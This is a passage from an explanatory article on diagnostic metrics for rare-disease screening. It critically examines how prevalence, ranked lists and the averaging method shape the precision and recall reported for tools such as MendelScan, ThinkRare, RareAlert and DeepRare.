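| Precision, using prevalence of coded diagnoses | 2.5% | 0.4–8.4% |
| Flags per 100,000 people | 3.7 | 1.2–7.7 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 1,167 | 125–4,006 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.96 | 0.87–0.99 |

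Counting true and false flags in this sample would have overstated precision, because the sample contained every known case among 24 million patients but only two million controls. Each disease was therefore about twelve times as common in the sample as in the whole database, and a true precision of 2.5% would have appeared to be about 24%. To correct for this, Boardman-Pretty and colleagues recalculated precision for the general population using two estimates of each disease's prevalence, one from the medical literature and one from the diagnostic codes in the database.

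Recall ranged from 0% to 100% across the algorithms, though some diseases had hardly any cases. Good syndrome had just one, so its recall could only be 0% or 100%. The algorithm for DiGeorge syndrome, which results from a missing piece of a chromosome, found 23% of patients, probably because GPs usually code the heart, palate and immune problems it causes. Recall was low for an algorithm for childhood hypophosphatasia, a bone disease, which relied partly on blood tests that GPs seldom order for children. One of the algorithms for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disorder that can damage the lungs and liver, had a specificity of 99.32%, which would be excellent for most medical tests but meant 679 flags per 100,000 people, more than 180 times the median. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues consider flag rates far above 20 per 100,000 unsuitable for general practice.

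Recall would probably be lower than the median of 3.8% among undiagnosed patients, the people the tool is meant to find. All the patients studied had already been diagnosed, and the algorithms flagged many of them only after diagnosis, since doctors often add symptoms and test results to a record once they know what is wrong. This was true of most flags for Turner syndrome. Results were more encouraging for common variable immunodeficiency, an immune disorder, with recall of 9.7% and precision of about 9–10%. Of the patients the algorithm found, 82% had met its criteria before they were diagnosed, by a median of 11 months.

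Boardman-Pretty and colleagues call precision "probably the most important metric". Coded records are often so sparse that many patients cannot be found in them, and looser rules would produce more false positives than GPs could review. The researchers aim to find as many patients as the codes allow while keeping precision high enough for wide use. For comparison, they cite an NHS standard for urgent cancer referrals, which requires a precision of at least 3%, and say many of the algorithms perform well by a similar threshold.

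The arithmetic mostly supports ranking precision above recall, although a company whose tool misses most patients has an obvious interest in that ranking. If looser rules for the 1-in-50,000 disease doubled recall but raised the false positive rate tenfold, they would find less than one extra patient per million people and add 306 false positives. The argument is weaker for a disease with an effective early treatment, where finding one extra patient might justify a great deal of reviewing.

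### One algorithm, two precisions

Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, had the highest precision of the 34 diseases, at 42% using the published prevalence and 10.7% using the coded one. For Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, a disorder of overgrowth, the figures were 35.3% and 10.2%. For each disease, both calculations used the same algorithm, recall and specificity.

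The odds form lets us compare the two prevalence estimates. For Williams syndrome, a precision of 42% is odds of 0.72 to 1, and a precision of 10.7% is odds of 0.12 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, so the published prevalence must be about six times the coded prevalence. For Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, the published prevalence must be about five times the coded one.

Boardman-Pretty and colleagues think the coded prevalence is probably too low, because some patients are undiagnosed and others have a diagnosis that nobody coded. Any such patients among the controls count as false positives when the algorithm flags them. But they also warn that published prevalence estimates for rare diseases are often very uncertain. The two 95% confidence intervals for Williams syndrome, 35–49% and 8–14%, don't overlap, so they evidently don't account for uncertainty about prevalence.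 That uncertainty matters more here than the sampling error the intervals cover.

A case-finding tool is only useful for people without a diagnosis. If the published figure is right, there may be many of them, because about five in six people with Williams syndrome in the database have no code for it. If the coded figure is right, few are left to find. Precision in the study counts everyone with the disease, including patients whose doctors already know about it, so even a precision of 42% doesn't mean that 42% of flags would lead to a new diagnosis.

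### What happened to 227 flagged patients

An earlier pilot, also Mendelian's own study, followed up flags in general practice. Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, ran algorithms for 76 diseases on the records of patients in one area of England between January 2019 and October 2020.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Records searched | 68,705 |
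| Flagged | 227 |
| Passed a review by doctors working for the study | 75 |
| Report sent to the GP practice | 36 |
| Feedback received | 28 |
| GP practice considered the diagnosis reasonable | 9 |
| New diagnosis confirmed by publication | 0 |

The pandemic and a reorganisation of local practices kept the other 39 reports from reaching GPs. For the 28 reports, practices replied that they had already excluded the disease in six patients and that ten had a clear alternative explanation. Three more had left the area or could not be matched to a record. The remaining nine cases were plausible. Of these, three had normal blood tests for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency and one had a negative genetic test for DiGeorge syndrome. Two had seen a cardiologist whose letter had not yet arrived, and the outcome for the other three was unavailable.

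The lack of confirmed new cases doesn't show that the algorithms fail. Of the 227 people flagged, 18 already had a diagnosis of the disease in question, which leaves 209 possible new cases. At a precision of 3%, about six of them would have the disease, and GPs received reports on fewer than half of those who passed review. With so few cases to find, it is not very surprising that none was confirmed. Buendia and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to measure precision or recall.

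The 18 known patients allow a rough estimate of recall. The area had 152 people with a code for one of the 76 diseases, so the tool found about 12% of them. If known patients count as successes, precision was at least 8%, though no new diagnosis had been confirmed. A developer could report either figure, but a GP would care about the new diagnoses.

Practices took 10 to 30 minutes to review a report. For the disease of 1 in 50,000, reviewing all 35 flags in a population of a million would take 6 to 18 hours, a short time to spend finding one patient. But flags add up across diseases. At the later study's median rate of 3.7 flags per 100,000 people, 76 algorithms would flag about 0.28% of people, close to the 0.33% that the pilot flagged. At the same median rate, one algorithm for each of the 6,527 entries in Orphanet would raise about 24,000 flags per 100,000 people, or nearly one for every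 four. Even a very specific method cannot be extended to every rare disease without raising more flags than doctors can review.

### Screening for any rare disease at once

One way around low prevalence is to ask first whether a patient has any rare disease, and only later which one. Rare diseases are common as a group, so the prevalence is far higher. In *RareAlert* (January 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues present a system of this kind and propose using it at every first visit to a doctor. The system is a small language model based on Qwen3-4B. It estimates the risk of a rare disease from a patient's basic details, medical history and physical examination, without laboratory tests or scans. They trained it on the risk scores and reasoning of ten other language models, including GPT-4.1.

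On cases held back from training, RareAlert had an AUROC of 0.917, higher than any language model in the comparison, including GPT-5. At the chosen threshold, recall was 77.8%, specificity 93.5% and precision 81.8%. The cases came from a dataset called RareBench (not the older benchmark of that name), in which 38,737 of 158,666 cases, or 24%, involved a rare disease. At 24% prevalence, this recall and specificity would give a precision of 79%. The reported precision and the reported accuracy of 89.2% both fit a test set in which about 27% of cases were rare, although random sampling within the rare and common groups should have kept the share at 24%.

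Chen and colleagues take RareAlert's high specificity and precision as signs that it would limit unnecessary investigations. But its recall and specificity are nearly the same as the example system's, so the earlier table shows roughly what would happen in other populations. At a prevalence of 5%, within the range estimated for the world's population, precision would be about 39%. Among 10,000 patients, the system would raise about 1,000 flags, 389 of them correct, and miss 111 people with a rare disease. At 1%, which might be more realistic if most people with a rare disease already had a diagnosis, precision would be about 11%, with 78 correct flags out of 721.

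RareAlert's positive likelihood ratio is only 12, compared with a median of 1,167 for the MendelScan algorithms, yet its reported precision is 82% and theirs is about 3%. This difference in precision comes entirely from prevalence. RareAlert benefits legitimately from covering all rare diseases together, but it also benefits unfairly from being tested on a collection in which one case in four was rare.

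Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold without regard to prevalence. They used the Youden index, which selects the threshold with the highest sum of recall and specificity, and therefore the highest balanced accuracy. They say clinics could adjust the threshold to their resources and tolerance for false positives. This adjustment would be essential if the system were used to screen everyone.

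A recall of 78% and a specificity of 93.5% may also not hold in practice. To find rare cases, Chen and colleagues searched the medical literature for case reports on every disease in Orphanet, which produced 268,087 candidates. Another 164,634 came from hospital records, nearly all from a single medical centre. After screening these, they used language models, with some human checking, to sort the remaining cases into rare and common by final diagnosis. Most of the rare cases therefore probably came from published reports, and many of the common ones from hospital records.

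If so, the task may have been easier than real screening, though this is an inference the study did not test. Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to include the details that point to it. They are also more likely to publish striking cases than vague ones. At a patient's first visit, nobody has yet picked out the relevant details. The model may even have learned to tell journal articles from hospital notes, which would raise its score without helping it diagnose patients. Chen and colleagues did use a language model to convert every case to the same format, which may have removed some differences in style, but it could not restore details missing from the original reports.

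The hospital cases could bias the result in the other direction. People in hospital are usually sicker than those at a first visit to a GP, so they may look more like patients with a rare disease. Specificity might therefore be higher among people who see a GP about a cough or a sore back. Testing the model on rare and common cases from the same source would help separate these effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data are retrospective and that the system needs testing and calibration elsewhere.

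### A 70% success rate in Ottawa

ThinkRare, a tool at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO), also looks for any rare genetic disease, but it raises very few flags. It applies expert-written rules to children's hospital records and prompts clinicians to consider genetic testing. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the tool had led to 21 new diagnoses by August 2026, with a success rate of 70%.

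The denominator of that rate is the number of children with genetic test results, not the number screened or flagged. In February 2026, the CHEO Research Institute (2026) reported that 41 children had been referred for genetic testing since the tool's introduction, and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. If 21 diagnoses are 70% of the results, about 30 children had results by August. An undated article, the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*, reports 17 diagnoses and a rate of 71%, which fits 24 children with results. With only 30 results, a 95% confidence interval for the 70% rate runs from about 52% to 83%. The CHEO Foundation's *World-first AI algorithm developed at CHEO leads to rare disease diagnosis* reported earlier that the first three children tested had all received a diagnosis.

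The success rate therefore describes only flagged children whom clinicians chose to refer and whose tests had produced a result. The University of Ottawa article gives a rate of 5 to 10 flags a month. The CHEO Research Institute's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder* gave March 2025 as the planned start of clinical use. If the tool started then and kept to that rate, it had flagged between 55 and 120 children by the time clinicians had referred 41. The share of all flagged children who turn out to have a rare disease could be well below 70%.

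Still, a high precision is plausible here because the prevalence is fairly high. The University of Ottawa article estimates that 1–3% of children have a rare genetic disorder. At a prevalence of 2%, flagging and referral together would need a likelihood ratio of about 114 to reach a precision of 70%. The median MendelScan algorithm has a likelihood ratio ten times as high, but its precision is about 3%.

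ThinkRare's recall is much less certain. If 1–3% of the roughly 300,000 children in its records have a rare genetic disorder, its 21 diagnoses are less than 1% of those 3,000 to 9,000 children. This suggests that the tool finds only a small part of the total, though it isn't a measure of recall, since many of those children already have a diagnosis and others were still waiting for tests. ThinkRare's success rate is also higher than that of usual referrals, only about a third of which lead to a diagnosis. It may therefore be selecting the clearest cases and leaving out many children who would also be worth testing. Ivan Terekhov, who helped lead the project, told Spichak that it can spot the "low-hanging fruit" but misses information in doctors' notes and other free text.

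A test at another hospital gives a rough figure for recall. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) applied a modified version of ThinkRare's rules at Boston Children's Hospital, as part of its own screening system, which uses several language-model agents. The rules flagged 2,678 of 175,842 eligible patients, or 1.5%. The eligible patients included 2,049 from a separate registry of children with rare diseases who had had their DNA sequenced. The paper reports an odds ratio of 3.3 for the rules alone, which implies a recall of about 5%. When Liu and colleagues also required a high risk score from a statistical model, they found 3.5% of the registry patients.

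They also report a precision of 80% for patients whom both the rules and the model had flagged, but here precision means the share who should be offered genetic testing. A genetic counsellor reviewed the records of 15 of these flagged patients, who had no sign of later genetic testing, and judged that 12 should be offered it. Liu and colleagues cite a diagnosis rate of 25–50% for sequencing in suspected genetic disease. If that rate applied to the 80%, only 20–40% of the flagged patients would receive a diagnosis.

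Judging from the Boston figures, the rules also flagged registry patients only about three times as often as other patients. ThinkRare's success rate in Ottawa would require a far higher ratio. Liu and colleagues point out that the rules depend on the codes used at CHEO and don't transfer easily, and the other patients in Boston may have included some with undiagnosed rare diseases. Part of the 70% may also be due to the clinicians in Ottawa, who decide which flagged children to refer.

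## Recall in ranked lists of diagnoses

MendelScan and ThinkRare give a yes or a no, while DeepRare gives the doctor a list of five diseases, ranked from most to least likely. Recall and precision still apply to such a list, but usually only one of the five diseases can be right, which limits precision to 20% however well the system performs.

### How researchers score a list

To measure recall, researchers test a system on patients whose diagnoses they know, withhold the diagnoses from it, and look for the right disease on each list it produces. If the system puts the right disease first for 50 of 100 patients, and between second and fifth place for another 20, its recall@1 is 50% and its recall@5 is 70%.

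Some papers call recall@5 "top-5 accuracy", because each list counts as one answer that is either right or wrong. Others call it a hit rate, or Hit@5. These names all refer to the same number as long as each patient has exactly one true diagnosis. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hospital patients who had an average of 1.3 rare diseases each, so it had to report two hit rates. With ten names per list, the best model's hit rate was 35% counted by patient and 40% counted by disease.

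Top-5 accuracy has little to do with ordinary accuracy. When a system chooses from the 6,527 entries in Orphanet, every disease it leaves off the list counts as a negative answer, and nearly all of those answers are correct. A list with the right disease and four wrong ones is therefore 99.94% accurate, and a list with five wrong ones is 99.91% accurate. An empty list scores highest, at 99.98%, which is an extreme case of the accuracy paradox.

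### Why longer lists have lower precision

Suppose N patients each have one true diagnosis, and a system gives each of them k different names. If H of the lists contain the right diagnosis, recall@k is H / N. The system has given N × k names in total and H of them are right, so:

Precision@k = H / (N × k) = recall@k / k

In the example, precision is 50% for the first diagnosis alone and 70 / 500, or 14%, for all five. Even a perfect system could not exceed 20% with five diagnoses or 10% with ten. Adding a diagnosis to every list cannot lower recall, but it lowers precision unless the new position holds the right diagnosis at least as often as the positions above it do on average. That shouldn't happen if the system ranks more likely diseases first.

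A precision of 14% therefore means something different for ranked lists than for flags, most of which would be false alarms. With a precision@5 of 14%, the five listed diagnoses include the correct one for seven out of ten patients. For these patients, the doctor has to work out which of the five is correct, which may take a moment's thought or several expensive tests.

How long a list should be depends on how many candidates someone will check. In *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the task was to rank a patient's genes by how likely each was to explain the illness. Claude models working from a prompt alone put the right gene first in 12–15% of cases and among the first 100 in 70–76%. Because each case had one right gene, at most 0.76% of those 100 genes were right on average. Exomiser put the right gene first in about half the cases, so a laboratory that reads only the top of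 the list would learn little from the language models' recall@100.

Lee and colleagues' system, which reranks the list from an older program, raised recall@1 to about 78%. But it moved the right gene out of first place in 20 of the 229 patients for whom the older program had ranked it first. A rise in recall@k is a net change, so the ranking can still get worse for some patients.

### DeepRare's results

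In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,563 cases from nine datasets. The system runs by default on DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, and has a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. In the main test, it received only each patient's HPO terms.

| Test set | Source of cases | Cases | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | Uploaded by researchers | 624 | 72.6% | 84.6% |
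| MyGene2 | Uploaded by patients and scientists | 146 | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| MME | Published literature | 40 | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| HMS | Outpatient clinic in Hannover | 88 | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| LIRICAL | Published literature | 370 | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| DDD | Published literature | 2,283 | 43.0% | 56.7% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Hospital in Boston | 1,875 | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Xinhua | Hospital in Shanghai | 975 | 58.3% | 74.4% |

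DeepRare's average recall@1 is 57.2%, compared with 33.4% for the next best method, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This average covers the first seven rows and weights each dataset equally, so the 40 patients in MME count as much as the 2,283 in DDD. If every patient counted equally, DeepRare's recall@1 would be about 44%, and its lead would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 15.

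A version running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best single result, 78% on MME (31 of 40 patients), but it scored only 19% on the Boston records, where the default version scored 29%. Zhao and colleagues explain that published cases are often typical and well documented, while hospital records include incomplete notes and complications of surgery. The Shanghai result shows that hospital patients are not always so hard to diagnose, although that hospital's records came from a service specialising in genetic diseases.

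Some of DeepRare's success depends on having similar cases in its case bank. On RAMEDIS, GPT-4o alone had a recall@1 of 35%. Adding the case bank raised it to 70%, whereas adding web searches, other tools and a second check of the hypotheses, without the case bank, raised it only to 37%. Zhao and colleagues had removed identical cases from the bank, and doctors also learn from earlier patients, but a newly described disease has few earlier patients to learn from. DeepRare's recall@1 was 37% on about 150 Shanghai cases whose diseases were missing from the bank. These cases were also harder for other reasons, since DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 26% on them and 42% on all the Shanghai cases.

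Adding exome data raised DeepRare's recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 Shanghai patients with exome tests, and from 33.3% to 63.6% for 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan. Exomiser, which DeepRare uses as one of its tools, reached 55.9% in the Shanghai group and 58.0% in the Hunan group.

### DeepRare and five physicians

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. They started with 200 of the Shanghai cases and excluded 37 that physicians thought contained too little information. DeepRare and the five physicians received the same HPO terms for the remaining 163. The five physicians could use search engines but not AI.

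| | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Physicians, on average | 54.6% | 65.6% | Unknown |

DeepRare gave 815 diagnoses, and 128 of them were right, a precision of 15.7%. The physicians' precision can't be calculated the same way, because they could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident. If they always listed five, their precision was 13.1%, slightly below DeepRare's. If they listed two on average, it was about 33%, about twice DeepRare's.

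The physicians' short lists can also lower their recall, because a doctor who lists only one diagnosis gets no credit for a correct one that would have come fourth. Their 65.6% is therefore their recall at whatever list length they chose. Recall@1 is the fairer comparison, and DeepRare leads there by about ten percentage points. Its recall@1 was 64.4% on 163 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 71%.

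Both sides worked without the patient's story, which doctors normally have. Yang and colleagues gave full records of 110 patients to their own model, RareSeek-R1, and to nine physicians, who had no reference materials. The model put the right diagnosis first in 47% of cases, or 58% when it could use a database of genes, symptoms and diseases. Junior physicians averaged 38%, middle-level physicians 48% and senior physicians 58%. The records covered only 12 diseases, so this was a much narrower test than DeepRare's.

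### Why other studies report lower recall

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the DeepRare paper, compared seven language models with Exomiser, an older kind of program, on 5,213 published cases. Three of the language models were specialised for medicine, and Exomiser was given no genetic data. Exomiser put the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model. Two of the authors, Damian Smedley and Julius Jacobsen, helped develop Exomiser.

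Recall was lower still in MIMIC-RD. Eiz AlDin and colleagues used a program to extract symptoms from the hospital notes of 145 patients, then asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a recall@1 of 19% and a recall@10 of 35%, counted by patient. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and the study included none of the leading closed models, although the researchers describe the models they tested as state of the art.

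Much of the disagreement between Reese and colleagues' results and DeepRare's disappears if one compares only language models without added tools. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had an average recall@1 of 26% without DeepRare's tools, close to Reese and colleagues' figure, and 56% with them. Reese and colleagues tested language models by themselves, so their result doesn't measure how well a system built around one performs.

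Recall depends heavily on the input. Yang and colleagues ran RareSeek-R1 twice on 4,306 hospital records. Its recall@1 was 68.4% with the full text and 19.2% with only the HPO terms that a program had extracted from it. The terms leave out much of what helps a doctor, such as the course of the illness, earlier treatments and the results of many tests.

Exomiser depends even more on clean input. Its recall@1 was 5.7% on the automatically extracted terms, but Yang and colleagues measured 27% on the 5,213 cases in Phenopacket Store, a public collection of published cases with carefully prepared terms. They also removed every extracted term that the HPO's maintainers do not list for the patient's true disease. Among patients with more than four matching terms, this raised Exomiser's recall@5 from 13% to 43%. A clinic could not clean its data this way without already knowing the diagnosis. MIMIC-RD's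 patients had about 128 extracted symptoms each, many of them probably unrelated to the rare disease, whereas DeepRare's test sets averaged between 4 and 19 terms per patient.

Full records may also make the task too easy. RareSeek-R1 had a recall@1 of 47.5% from the chief complaint alone, which is usually a line or two about why the patient came. That is surprisingly high, possibly because some complaints already mention a suspected or known disease. The records also contained some genetic results. A system could score well by repeating a diagnosis that a doctor had nearly reached, but this would not shorten the patient's wait for a diagnosis.

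These differences make it risky to rank systems by figures from separate papers. Zhao, Luo and colleagues give the same warning in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, a 2026 review of 81 studies on rare diseases in children. They recommend interpreting each result in light of its task, inputs, reference diagnosis and study design.

### Models released in 2026

There is no sign that newer models have much higher recall. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested GPT-5.4 on LIRICAL, one of DeepRare's test sets. Without tools, its recall@1 was 35%. Zhao and colleagues had measured 31% for GPT-4o and 38% for the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 370 cases. The two studies used different models to judge the answers, so differences of a few points mean little. On 873 cases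 from Phenopacket Store, GPT-5.4 without tools scored 23%, almost the same as the best language model in Reese and colleagues' test.

Progress on other diagnostic tasks has been much faster. On the 333 clinical tasks in *KlinikeBench* (2026), GPT-4o mini had a diagnosis score of 51%, GPT-4.1 had 74%, GPT-6 Astra had 87% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91%. These high scores may not carry over to thousands of rare diseases, but the contrast suggests that a short list of symptoms may contain too little information for better models to improve the diagnosis.

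Nguyen and colleagues' system, liteOdyssey, gives a language model tools for looking up genes, diseases and papers, along with written instructions on how to weigh the evidence. Clinicians approved changes to the instructions over 42 rounds of practice on 50 cases. The full system raised GPT-5.4's recall@1 from 35% to 59% on LIRICAL and from 23% to 60% on the Phenopacket Store cases. The gains held for diseases that were not among the practice cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with the same instructions.

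The gain was much smaller for real patients who had been hard to diagnose. The test used 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness ordinary investigations have failed to explain. The network had eventually diagnosed all 515. GPT-5.3 alone had a recall@1 of 16.7%. With a version of liteOdyssey adapted to such patients, its recall@1 was 20.4% and its recall@5 was 31.8%, so the correct diagnosis was missing from the top five for about two thirds of patients.

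The patients were certainly harder to diagnose, since other doctors had already failed. The difference may also arise because the public test cases come largely from medical papers, which both liteOdyssey and DeepRare search. If a search turns up the report a test case came from, the system is partly looking up the answer. This is less likely with private hospital records. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from such searches, but the possibility is a good reason to give the hospital figures more weight.

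### Combining several models' lists

Language models often disagree about the same patient. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind RareAlert, tries to use that disagreement. The researchers asked several models for likely diagnoses based on what a doctor would know at a first visit. Together, the models named an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient, and two models' top-five lists typically had only one or two diseases in common.

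Showing a doctor the whole pool would give the highest recall, but with 26.7 suggested diagnoses per patient, precision could not exceed about 3.7%. RareLens instead uses a trained program to weigh the models' suggestions and reduce them to one short list.

On 8,567 cases, RareLens's list had a recall@1 of 65.5% and a recall@5 of 79.6%, compared with 57.1% and 72.3% for GPT-5, the best single model. Precision@5 was therefore 15.9% for RareLens and 14.5% for GPT-5. RareLens scored higher on both recall@5 and precision@5 because its five entries included the correct diagnosis more often. When the systems also had laboratory results and scans, RareLens's recall@5 rose to 96.1% and its precision@5 to 19.2%, just under the maximum of 20%.

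Recall@5 gives a list the same credit whether the right diagnosis is first or fifth. Chen and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a list 1 point if the right diagnosis is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the points. RareLens scored 0.71 at the first visit.

Pooling can find the right diagnosis even when most models miss it. RareLens correctly diagnosed 15.3% of the cases in which at least ten models ranked the wrong disease first. Pooling presumably can't help much if no model suggests the disease.

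RareLens scored higher than DeepRare, but so did the ordinary models in RareLens's test. GPT-5 had a recall@1 of 57% in that test and 58% on Yang and colleagues' full records from outside hospitals, but only 35% on RareBench, a collection of symptom lists that includes LIRICAL and RAMEDIS. RareLens worked from written histories, many taken from published case reports of the kind that may have made RareAlert's task easier.

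### Patients who have no rare disease

Every patient in these ranking tests had a rare disease. The tests therefore can't measure how often a system would name a rare disease for a patient who doesn't have one, even if the system's recall@k is high.

DeepRare is instructed to list five rare diseases, and it keeps searching until at least one candidate remains. It will therefore name a rare disease even for someone who is healthy or has a common infection, unless such patients are screened out beforehand.

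If a share q of patients have a rare disease and the system suggests a rare disease for every patient, its top-ranked diagnosis is correct for a share q × recall@1 of all patients. The table applies this calculation to DeepRare's average recall of 57.2% for the first diagnosis and 67.5% for the first five, assuming that recall stays the same in each group.

| Patients with a rare disease | First name is right | Share of all five names that are right |
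|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the tests | 57% | 13.5% |
| One in three | 19% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

A genetics clinic might resemble the middle row, and a general practice the last one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they designed DeepRare for people who already suspect a rare disease. In a supplement, they tested a possible first step, in which DeepSeek-V3 classified each case as rare or common. They used cases from 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who had common diseases or were healthy. DeepSeek-V3 found 91% of the rare cases, but it also classified about 63% of the others as rare, so its precision was only 27%.

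A separate classifier, trained for this task on 114,934 descriptions of patients, did far better, with a recall of 86%, a precision of 84% and a specificity of about 96%. As with RareAlert, the precision was measured in a group in which a fifth of the people had a rare disease. If only 5% had one, the precision would be about 52%.

If this classifier screened patients before DeepRare, and the two steps made their errors independently, the first diagnosis listed would be right for about 30% of the people who received a list, instead of 2.9%, at a prevalence of 5%. But the classifier would screen out 14% of patients with a rare disease, so the share of all such patients whose correct diagnosis came first would fall from 57% to about 49%. Zhao and colleagues did not report a test of the two steps together.

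Other researchers had suitable patients but did not test ranking on them. Chen and colleagues used the 114,689 cases without a rare disease in the RareLens collection to test screening. They evidently left these cases out of the ranking test, since its 8,567 cases are almost exactly a fifth of the collection's 42,836 rare disease cases. Eiz AlDin and colleagues started with 1,000 hospital patients and kept only the 145 with a confirmed rare disease. Running the models on the remaining patients would have shown what diagnoses the models give people who probably have no rare disease, as long as the instructions allowed "no rare disease" as an answer.

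The problem also occurs outside rare disease research. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases of common and rare diseases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. Running on OpenAI's o3, it was right in 80% of cases, while 21 general physicians averaged 20% on a subset of 56. The physicians could not look anything up or consult a specialist.

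Nori and colleagues state that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they "could not measure false positive rates". They did measure the cost of visits and tests, which captures part of the harm of pursuing wrong diagnoses. That version of MAI-DxO spent about $2,400 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,963 for the physicians. But a system that spends little on ill patients could still order a long series of tests for someone whose symptoms would have gone away.

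Researchers can include unaffected people naturally by enrolling patients before anyone knows the diagnosis, but this is uncommon. Only 12 of the 81 studies in Zhao, Luo and colleagues' review had a prospective part, which followed patients forward in time.

Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the code*, recruited 100 adults at the rare disease centre in Bonn, Germany, between 2020 and 2022. Each had been ill without a diagnosis for at least six months, and either the patient or a doctor suspected a rare disease. Specialists from several fields discussed each case and suggested diagnoses and next steps. The researchers then entered the same information into Isabel, a diagnostic tool that dates from 1999 and is not a modern language model.

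Isabel made 4,016 suggestions, about 40 per patient. Of the 1,000 suggestions ranked in the top ten for each patient, 40 matched something the specialists had proposed. Thirty-four patients had at least one match. Of the suggestions Isabel marked "more likely", 5.8% matched, about twice the rate for the rest, so its ranking was somewhat informative.

The 4% match rate measures agreement with the specialists, who may have been wrong, so it only resembles precision@10. Data rules prevented Sendtner and colleagues from learning the patients' final diagnoses, so when Isabel named a disease that the specialists had not considered, the suggestion could have been wrong or could have been the diagnosis they had missed.

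## Averaging over thousands of diseases

DeepRare's recall@1 is a single figure for more than 3,000 diseases, and it would hardly change if the system never recognised some of them. The averaging method determines whether a score reflects such a failure. A micro average counts every patient equally, so the most common diseases dominate it. To give each disease equal weight, researchers can use a macro average, which is the mean of the scores calculated separately for each disease.

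### Three diseases and 1,000 patients

In an imaginary clinic, each of 1,000 patients has disease A, B or C, and a system must give each patient exactly one diagnosis.

| | Called A | Called B | Called C | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has A** | 890 | 8 | 2 | 900 | 98.9% |
| **Has B** | 20 | 68 | 2 | 90 | 75.6% |
| **Has C** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| **Total** | 915 | 77 | 8 | 1,000 | |
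| **Precision** | 97.3% | 88.3% | 50% | | |

The system diagnoses 962 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 96.2%. Micro precision and micro recall come from adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all three diseases before dividing. A patient with C whom the system diagnoses with A counts as a false negative for C and a false positive for A. Each of the 38 errors therefore adds one false positive and one false negative to the totals, so micro precision and micro recall are both 962 / (962 + 38), or 96.2%. Accuracy, micro precision and micro recall are always equal for such a system, so a paper that reports all three gives no more information than one that reports only accuracy.

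The macro averages are much lower. Macro precision is 78.5%, the mean of 97.3%, 88.3% and 50%, and macro recall is 71.5%. If the system correctly diagnosed one more patient with C, macro recall would rise by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy by only 0.1. A patient with C counts 90 times as much in macro recall as a patient with A, because A has 90 times as many patients. Neither average is much use to someone with C, who has a 40% chance of a correct diagnosis.

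Suppose 90% of patients have disease A and the rest have B or C. A rule that diagnoses everyone with A has an accuracy of 90% but a macro recall of 33.3%. Its macro precision depends on how undefined values are handled, because the rule never predicts B or C and their precision is 0 / 0. Counting those two as zero gives a macro precision of 30%, and leaving them out gives 90%. A system that covers thousands of diseases may never predict many of them, so readers need to know which convention a paper used.

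Accuracy is a poor measure to macro-average. As with ranked lists, nearly every disease the system doesn't name counts as a right answer, so with 7,000 diseases, a system that misdiagnosed every patient would still have an average accuracy of 99.97%.

### Systems that may decline to answer

Micro precision and micro recall differ once a system can decline to answer. Suppose the system in the clinic declines to diagnose the 100 patients it is least sure about, and that it would have been wrong about 30 of them. It now gives 900 diagnoses, and 892 are right. Micro precision rises to 892 / 900, or 99.1%, while micro recall falls to 892 / 1,000, or 89.2%. Accuracy is 89.2% if unanswered cases count as errors and 99.1% if they are left out.

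Declining can also completely hide a system's failure to diagnose the rarest disease. If the 100 patients included all ten with C, recall for C would fall from 40% to zero, but a paper that reported only the 99.1% would make the system look better.

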